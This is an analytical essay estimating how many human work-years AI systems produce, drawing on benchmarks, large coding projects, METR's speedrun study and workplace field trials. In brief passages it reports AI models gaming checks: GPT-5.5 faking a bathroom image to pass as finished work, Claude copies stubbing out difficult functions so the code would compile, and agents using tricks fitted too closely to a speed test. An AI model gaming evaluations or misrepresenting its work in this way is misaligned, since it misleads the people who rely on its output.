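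A doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's fastest published figure of 89 days, but this doesn't mean that models improved faster on ordinary office tasks. With a slope of 1.08, METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days correspond to gains of about 0.6 and 1.3 in log-odds per year, both larger than the 0.411 for office tasks.

The horizon makes even less sense within some occupations. In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. In legal work, success rates were slightly higher on longer tasks, so the horizon calculated from the formula would shrink as models improved. The Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons for the RLI for the same reason.

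Errors in the workers' time estimates could also make the curve look too flat and the doubling time too short. Most workers gave their estimates after seeing the AI's answers. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones would still make the doubling time look somewhat too short.

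A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much it can add to output. Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue, which they consider an optimistic scenario for AI progress. Raising the success rate from 70% to 97% would increase gross output from the same set of tasks by less than 40%. For output to grow exponentially for long, people would have to give AI many more tasks, or longer ones.

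### Counting only work that matches an expert's

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) value each piece of work by whether it is accepted. They ran five openly available models on GDPval's 220 public tasks and measured the energy each attempt used. A result that beats or matches the expert's is worth the expert's recorded time multiplied by the median wage for that occupation. Any other result is worth zero, but its computing cost and energy still count.

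GLM 5.2, the model with the highest output, produced an average of $74.19 of work per task for $1.92 of computing. It saved 1.64 hours of expert time, after subtracting its own running time, and used 0.43 megajoules (about 0.12 kilowatt-hours). These averages give more weight to larger sectors of the economy. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, produced 56% of GLM's net value with 23% of the energy, so its net value per joule was 2.5 times as high.

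More hardware helped much less. When another model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on eight H100 chips instead of one, it finished 22% sooner and produced nearly the same value, but used more than three times the energy.

At GLM's rate, saving a century of expert work would take about 122,000 tasks. The computing would cost around $234,000 and use as much energy as a 1.7-kilowatt heater running for a year. These figures leave out the time experts would need to check the results. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per result, checking would take about 220,000 hours, slightly more than the century of work saved. Checking may be quicker in practice, since GDPval's experts had to compare each result with another, but it clearly matters far more than the electricity.

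The saving also depends on whether the expert uses AI. Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts who did. These experts took 23% less time, and GLM matched or beat their work about half as often. GLM's net value per joule fell by 70% and its time saved per joule by 65%, although its output was the same. The expert without AI is the right comparison for measuring human-equivalent hours, but a firm whose staff already use AI would gain much less by handing the whole task to AI.

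The results may also be too generous because another language model did the judging. Experts agreed with 23 of the 32 decisions they checked. The Center for AI Safety had worse results with an automated judge for the RLI. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the malformed 3D model to notice.

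### What partly good work is worth

An all-or-nothing rule can hide a lot of useful work, because it counts a result that needs ten minutes of corrections the same as an empty file. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's. These experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, but preferred 23% to the human's work. They found the remaining 48% or so acceptable but not as good as the human's.

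A firm willing to use any acceptable result could therefore have used about 82% of GPT-5's results, compared with the 39% that won. This lower standard alone would raise net output per task, after subtracting the 109 minutes of review, from 49 minutes to about 220.

The ratings from Mertens and colleagues show a similar pattern. Scores of 4 to 6, which mean that an answer is useful but needs edits, count as failures in the study. At most about a tenth of the answers scored below 4, so roughly three in ten scored from 4 to 6.

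The value of a partly good result depends on how long it takes to repair. Suppose a task would take a person ten hours. If the AI's version needs two hours of corrections, it saves eight hours, minus the time spent checking it. If it needs twelve hours of corrections, it saves nothing, and the user should throw it away. An all-or-nothing rule gives both versions a value of zero.

Counting only accepted work is still a sensible starting point, because it doesn't give AI credit for unusable work. But it may leave out a lot of useful labour. If the roughly 202 projects that Fable 5 failed were of average length, freelancers would have needed about 5,800 hours to complete them. The automation rate doesn't show how many of those hours a freelancer could have saved by starting from the AI's files.

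## Whole projects converted into human weeks and years

The average commission in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 29 hours. Claims that AI did years of work in days usually refer to a single, much larger software project, which somebody later converted into human time. Three projects from 2026 show how these conversions work. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test of large programming tasks, an AI model rebuilt a scientific toolkit called gotree. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used AI to translate his programming tool Bun into the Rust language. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports on an Anthropic experiment that one blog called 37 years of work in two weeks.

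| | gotree | Bun | C compiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lines of code | about 16,000 (original) | 535,496 (original) | about 100,000 (result) |
| AI time | 14 hours | 11 days | two weeks |
| Computing cost | $251 | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| People supervising | none | one engineer | one researcher |
| Estimate of human time | 2 to 17 weeks | three engineers for about a year | none from Carlini |
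| Who made the estimate | Epoch AI | Sumner | – |

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 tasks. In each one, a model has to write a new program that prints exactly the same output as an existing program. The model can run the existing program and gets its documentation and some example tests, but it can't read the program's code or use the internet. The output must also match on hidden tests, which make up about a third of the total.

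Gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a rarely used command. This counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule, which requires a perfect score, but Epoch AI reasonably treats it as a near-perfect copy.

Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 hours), so the model worked 6 to 49 times as fast. The computing cost $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work, which is about 0.25% to 2% of the cost of an engineer at $150 an hour. Redwood Research estimates that AI usually costs roughly 3% as much as a person for tasks at a model's 50% horizon, so gotree was cheaper than usual.

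Nobody would have paid for those hours, though, because the original gotree is free to download. An engineer who needed a similar toolkit also wouldn't have to reproduce every quirk of an existing one, so the estimate is for a harder job than most clients would commission.

The model may also have seen gotree's code in training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

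Quoting gotree alone also leaves out the failures. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI believes the hardest programs would take an engineer months, but its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives "weeks to months", which shows how loose such estimates are.

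On Epoch AI's range of estimates, an AI would have to complete between 294 and 2,500 projects like gotree to produce a century of human work, and the computing would cost $74,000 to $630,000. There would also have to be that many programs for the AI to imitate, and demand for the copies.

### Porting Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and is the tool behind the newspaper column that gave a rate of 99.5 work-years per year. Sumner wrote it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model he describes.

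He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, which produced a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Once Claude had fixed those, it worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes.

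Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders to get code to compile, he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject this.

He didn't publish how many hours he spent supervising, but even working around the clock for all eleven days would have taken only 264 hours, less than 5% of the 6,000 human hours he thinks the port was worth. The net output therefore depends almost entirely on his estimate of those 6,000 hours.

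That estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. If it has the same factor-of-four margin that METR found for estimates of its much shorter tasks, the work would have taken 0.75 to 12 work-years, and the computing cost would be $7 to $110 per human hour. Sumner also assumed that the engineers already knew the code thoroughly, and newcomers would have needed longer.

The 11 days end when all the tests passed, but most customers would not call the job finished at that point. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and it went through 11 rounds of security review. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the Rust version on 17 June, 45 days after he started. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, checked this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code.

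Three work-years in 45 days is a rate of 24 work-years a year, a quarter of the rate based on 11 days. (A company could run several ports at the same time, so neither figure is an upper limit.)

Even if the estimate of three work-years is right, Anthropic didn't save three work-years. Sumner writes that his team would never have done the port by hand and that the "realistic alternative was to do nothing". Epoch AI likewise treats such estimates for OpenAI's engineers as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI people would build less or build something different.

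### The compiler and "37 years of work"

Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler for the programming language C. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced one that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. He didn't estimate how long this would have taken people, but he said it cost a fraction of what it would cost him to do it himself.

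*AI Just Did 37 Years of Work in 2 Weeks* (George, 2026), posted two days after the announcement on a blog run by an AI agent, describes the task as building software that took thousands of engineers 37 years to develop. The post doesn't name the software, but the software is presumably GCC, a free compiler that dates from 1987.

The 37 years are a product's age, which doesn't measure how much work went into it. Over 37 years, one person working full-time would do 37 work-years, and 2,000 engineers would do 74,000. Bun was five years old when Sumner ported it, so counting its age as work would have turned his three work-years into "five years of work in 11 days".

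Claude's compiler is also far from equivalent to GCC. It doesn't produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors, so it calls GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a working program, were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, Claude's compiler produces slower programs than GCC with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features kept breaking existing ones.

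Finally, the people who built the first compilers had no finished ones to learn from. Claude had test suites that others had written over many years, including GCC's own, and Carlini had chosen parts of the design. His solution to the project's hardest coordination problem also required a correct compiler that already existed. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler only the rest, so that each agent could find a different fault.

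Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner thinks that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important, and that rewriting and translating software are becoming tasks for AI.

A fairer estimate would be the time a skilled engineer would need to reach the same incomplete result with the same tests and GCC at hand. Nobody has measured this, but the other two projects allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree implies 24 to 200 lines an hour, and Sumner's estimate for Bun implies 89. At those rates, 100,000 lines would take 500 to 4,250 hours, or between three months and a little over two years.

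Token counts give a second estimate of how long the compiler would take a human. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour of work on METR's tasks. At that ratio, the 140 million tokens Claude wrote correspond to 140 to 1,400 hours. The same ratio gives 690 to 6,900 hours for Bun. That range includes Sumner's figure of 6,000, so the ratio may be a reasonable guide.

Both methods are crude, but they give estimates of between a month and two years of one person's work. The true figure could be higher, because teams that have to design and document a product usually write far fewer lines per hour. The blog's figure of 37 work-years implies 11 lines a day, which is slow but not absurd for a commercial team, so the figure may be less wrong than the reasoning behind it.

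Carlini's own time matters more here than Sumner's did for Bun. He put most of his effort into the tests and the system that ran the agents. If that took him two working weeks, or 80 hours, subtracting it would remove more than half of the lowest estimate but only 2% of the highest.

Some claims are too vague to convert into human hours. One Useful Thing reports that Fable worked alone for nine hours on software projects that would have taken a team "well over a week". A team of two would have needed more than 80 human hours, and a team of five more than 200.

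### Comparing what AI and people spend

In all three projects, the AI imitated something that already existed, and tests could show when it had finished. Much research has no such end point, because there is always another possible improvement. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed a measure in July called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only below that budget.

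METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) explained that such contests are useful because their history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took.

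To estimate the human effort, METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours for a total speed-up of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussions around it, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with both figures, Claude's total was 37% too low. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

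Finished code is a poor guide to effort. In one of the six records, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the resulting change was small and the model estimated about seven hours. Both contributors said most of their time went into failed ideas. This is less of a problem when estimating a port like Bun's, where the design is already settled.

METR estimates that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human effort, or 0.8 work-years, although the contest had been running for almost two years. The estimate excludes around 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work of researchers whose published methods the contributors borrowed.

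METR then gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with the $3,300 horizon and a final speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%.

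### Why the exchange rate changes with the budget

METR also calculated what the horizons would be if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 or $10,000. For Opus 4.8 they were $120 and $14,400. Each of these shows how far the model had got at that level of spending. If people get 1% for $1,000 and the curves cross at $120, for example, Opus 4.8 had achieved 0.12% for $120. This makes it possible to work out how much human labour each AI dollar replaced, using METR's main estimate of $2,500 per 1%:

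| Spending on Opus 4.8 | Speed-up | Human hours for the same speed-up | Human labour replaced per AI dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120 | 0.12% | 2 | $2.50 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | 22 | $1.00 |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | 24 | $0.25 |

The last row is probably extrapolated beyond the end of the run, since METR's limit was about $10,000. Increasing spending from $3,300 to $14,400 adds only two hours of human work. Converting AI work into human hours at the first row's rate gives ten times as many hours as using the last row's rate.

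METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the low apples, which are certain kinds of improvement such as small adjustments to settings, but they can't reach the rest. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because those apples are gone. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. Within the range METR studied, the contributors' cost per 1% improvement stayed roughly constant as training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half.

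The human rate changed during the contest. Up to about the nineteenth record, contributors mostly copied or adapted existing techniques, and a 1% speed-up cost only about $200. Any exchange rate therefore depends on how much people or other agents have already done to the thing being improved. Record 78 already contained some improvements by AI, which probably made the agents look worse.

If a company spends $3,300 on an agent whose expenditure horizon is $3,300, it gains exactly what people would have achieved for the same money, so it saves nothing. To save money, it should stop spending on the agent earlier, when the next dollar would buy more improvement from a person.

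The dollar figures are also very sensitive to the estimate of human cost. Raising that cost from $1,000 to $10,000 per 1% multiplies the horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120. METR considers comparisons between models more reliable, but even these can change with the estimate, and at $1,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead, with a horizon of $160.

The contest's maintainer estimated that only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 would be good enough to include. Some of the rest depended on tricks that fitted this test too closely, such as switching off part of the training just before the target. The maintainer liked a few ideas but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

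On these figures, Opus 4.8 produced a usable speed-up of about 0.9%, which would take people 14 hours, and GPT-5.5 produced one of 0.5%, which would take them eight. If each run cost $10,000, the cost per hour of accepted human-equivalent work was about $700 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5, compared with at most $3.14 for gotree. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of them. Even if the experiments had been free, the cost would have been roughly $70 to $375 per hour.

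AI work was hundreds of times cheaper per human hour when the model had a finished program to imitate than when it had to improve on one that experts had already refined. Applying the gotree rate to all AI work would therefore give a total that is far too high, and applying the speedrun rate to ports and copies would be just as misleading.

These horizons describe models working alone, and METR expects that a person who uses AI well could do better than a person or a model alone. The horizons may also understate what newer models can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps than its predecessor for similar performance. That should make each improvement cheaper. But METR found that lower costs alone would barely change the largest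 speed-up its agents reached, so a much longer horizon would require a model that can find improvements the others missed.

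## Field studies of time saved and output in workplaces

Most people who use AI at work give it part of a task, check the result and do the rest themselves, so a model's speed alone is a poor guide to how much more they finish. Field studies measure the effect by comparing people's work with and without AI. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a 180% increase, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The best data are about programmers, because their tools record every change they make.

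### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. The 16 programmers had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use it.

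AI increased the programmers' average time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

This design measures net output directly, because the time with AI includes writing instructions and checking and correcting the results. The programmers spent 119 hours on jobs that would have taken 100 without AI, so their net output from AI was minus 19 hours, though they thought it was plus 20. The jobs were set in advance, so writing longer code or splitting one change into three couldn't raise the measured output.

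In earlier trials, programmers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI on set exercises. One exercise was to write a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the models' training data. The trial by Becker and colleagues was close to the opposite extreme, because its programmers knew their code extremely well. In this they were much like the maintainers who far outpaced contractors in METR's other experiment. The best model used in Becker's trial had a 50% time horizon of about an hour.

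METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. With AI, the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero. METR writes the first result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, but it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

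METR doesn't trust the new figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back jobs that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One participant avoided jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

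Leaving even one job out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI saves 49% of the time over all ten jobs, but if the programmer leaves out the long one, the measured saving is only 4%.

METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound, although it adds that the problem affects only a minority of programmers and jobs. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect and estimates a speedup of about 20%. This is some reason to doubt that including the missing jobs would reveal a doubling of speed, at least for the tools of late 2025.

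Timing jobs has also become harder. Programmers who use agents often start an unrelated job while they wait, and some told METR that they couldn't say how long each job had taken. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials with better pay, or trials in which each person uses AI for every job or for none. The second design would stop people from holding back particular jobs, but even more people might refuse to join.

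### One company's records

Company records don't depend on volunteers, but companies don't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which others usually review before somebody merges it into the main code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

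The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This ratio also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

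Even that figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who hadn't yet started give average effects of 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these estimates are too low, because the methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI, though most developers were using AI heavily by then. But the company's gains are probably larger than most firms would see, because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. The increase was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR's first trial found on mature projects.

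Pull requests per developer are roughly a net measure of output, because the time developers spend instructing and checking AI comes out of the same working month. (They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.) If each pull request represents as much human work as before, producing 1.46 times as many adds 0.46 work-years per developer per year, so 217 developers would add 100 work-years a year. At 1.14 times as many, it would take 714 developers. The company has several hundred engineers, so it could be gaining about 100 work-years a year.

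He and colleagues checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. That makes splitting unlikely, but AI tends to write longer code, so more lines don't prove that each change accomplished more.

The company also did less checking per change. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests received no human review at all. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. If the company later has to find and repair faults that a person would have caught, those hours should be subtracted from the gain.

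So far its records show little sign of this. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. At those rates, each developer opened about two pull requests a month that were never merged before, and nearly seven afterwards.

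Other companies seem to have had more trouble. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. The study by He and colleagues deserves more weight because these are a vendor's figures, reported secondhand. But that study covers only one company, and undone changes are a crude measure of quality.

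The computing was still cheap compared with wages. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That spending grew about 20-fold while pull requests grew only 1.7-fold, so counting tokens would have overstated the growth in output by a factor of 12.

### From code to software that people use

A merged change is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to finished software. They combined public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each person who started using a tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' work changed over the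 following 30 weeks.

They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and two kinds of agent. One kind works alongside the developer, who watches and approves its changes. The other works alone and submits a finished pull request. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of output without the tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

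| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | All tools combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The most quoted figure, a 180% increase in commits, is the sum of three separate estimates: 36% for people who took up autocomplete in 2022, 109% for agents working alongside people in 2025, and 34% for commits by agents working alone. No group of developers had a 180% increase. The combined figure for releases leaves out agents working alone because they can't make releases.

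The 180% figure also gives every developer equal weight, and the least active gained most. With agents working alongside them, developers who had averaged 0.4 commits a week increased their output by 217%, while those who had averaged 20.7 increased it by 62%. To estimate total work, it makes more sense to weight each group by its earlier output. Weighting the published figures for four activity groups this way reduces the three effects to about 23%, 70% and 11%, or 104% in total, so output roughly doubles instead of nearly tripling.

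Even this may partly reflect busy periods, since people tend to take up a new tool when they have a lot to do. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found 23% more commits. Docker may well have caused some of that increase by making people more productive, so they treat 23% as the most that busy periods could explain.

The increases shrink along the chain for several reasons. AI writes more lines for the same function, so the first row exaggerates the work done. After that, somebody has to decide which changes belong together, review them, test the whole and judge whether it is ready, and AI has sped up these steps much less than typing. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula that they fitted to the autocomplete figures:

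gain at the next stage = (0.75 × gain^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Gains here are multiples, as in the table. Entering 3.28 for lines of code gives 1.54 for files, and applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. The formula assumes that the work at every later stage stays the same, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%. We shouldn't take that as a real ceiling, because the two constants come from five data points and agents working alongside people have already raised releases by 20%, presumably by helping with the later stages too.

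The 20% estimate is shaky. It excludes most developers, because they had made no releases beforehand. Users of Claude Code made 29% more releases, but the increases for the other two tools were about 1% or less, with wide margins of error.

The last stage is the use of the finished software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. The number of new Android apps recovered only modestly from a long decline. Total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

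Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users, and that people aren't finding apps that suit them better. The second conclusion seems too strong. If 86% of 100,000 apps fail to find an audience, 14,000 succeed, compared with 10,500 out of 50,000 at the earlier rate. The number of apps with at least a small audience may therefore have grown by a third or more. Total use could still stay flat, because people have limited time for apps. New products also take a while to catch on, and the data cover barely a year of agents.

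### Time savings estimated from use

Other studies cover far more occupations by estimating time saved instead of counting output. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

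If both averages hold for the whole sample, people saved an average of 72 minutes per conversation. The 100,000 conversations would then contain 75 work-years of gross output and save 60 work-years. At that rate, saving 100 work-years would take about 167,000 conversations, a tiny part of the traffic on any large AI service.

Anthropic tested the method on software jobs with recorded times, and Claude ranked them by length nearly as well as the developers' own advance estimates did. This supports the estimates of unaided time, at least for software. The test doesn't show how much time users saved, because the conversation contains no record of what the user did next. Someone who spends half an hour checking and correcting the answer saves 42 minutes instead of 72, and someone who throws it away has lost time. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates leave out such work. GDPval's experts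 needed 109 minutes to check each result, so for demanding work the omitted time can exceed the estimated saving.

Worker surveys can account for time spent checking AI output, since people report on a whole week. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked American workers in November 2024 how many more hours they would have needed without generative AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that users saved about 3% of their working time, with no effect on their earnings or recorded hours.

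These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's. If AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, someone who saves 2.2 hours a week is using it on tasks that would have taken 2.75 hours, or about 7% of the working week. If each user saves 5.4% of their working time, 1,850 users would together save 100 work-years in a year.

But people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. METR's first group of programmers overestimated the saving by 39 percentage points, and an error a fraction of that size would erase a 5% saving. The same doubt applies to the much larger gains that Anthropic's own staff report. Surveys are better evidence that people find AI useful for a small part of their week than of how many hours it saves them.

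### Which stage a count of work-years should use

Lines of code and commits are poor measures of output because they are counted before anyone has accepted the work. The share of code written by AI is no better. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but according to the data published with the study, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. People would have written most of those functions anyway, and they still spent time on the ones AI wrote.

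Downloads and ratings come after an app is written, and they are evidence of what the work was worth rather than how long it would have taken a person. An app that nobody installs may still represent a year of human work, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A count of work-years should take accepted pieces of work, such as a merged change that somebody has properly reviewed or a commission that a client has paid for, and convert each one into human-equivalent hours. Releases are closer to a finished product, but a release can contain three changes or three hundred, so 30% more releases could mean much more than 30% more work, or less. None of these studies converts accepted work into human hours. He and colleagues have data on acceptances but no human times, and Becker and colleagues have human times for only 246 jobs.

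The available series are also too short to show exponential growth in delivered work. METR's two trials give two points, and METR considers the second unreliable. Demirer and colleagues compare different people using different tools, with a gap of more than two years between autocomplete and agents. The longest continuous series, from He and colleagues, follows the same company for 28 months. It contains one doubling, which took about a year, and a straight line fits one doubling as well as an exponential does. After another year, linear growth would bring each developer to about 67 pull requests a month, and exponential growth would bring them to about 93. One more year of data could therefore begin to separate the two, provided the company keeps counting in the same way.

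Delivered work has grown more slowly than time horizons. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the best model's 50% time horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours, while output per developer at this company roughly doubled, from all causes combined.

Researchers also disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, and the effect on their commits rose sharply once the stronger Opus 4.5 came out. They conclude that better models drive most of the growth. In the company's records, the gain rises with each developer's accumulated use of AI, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a fake release date in August 2025, it showed as large an effect as the real ones. If practice is the main cause, each person's gains should level off once they have learned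 to use the tools, but if better models are, output could keep rising with each release for as long as people can review what the models produce.

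## AI work inside AI laboratories

Companies that build AI use more AI labour per person than most workplaces. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, nearly three times what the average developer in He and colleagues' company used in a month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Over a year, this comes to 8.3 work-years of running time per researcher.

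The time an agent spends running doesn't equal the time a person would need for the same work, since agents are faster than people on some tasks and fail at others. But if large amounts of AI labour can speed up a whole field, the effect should appear first in AI research. METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt to measure this effect.

### How METR estimated the rate of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on 11 weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it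 access and tokens.

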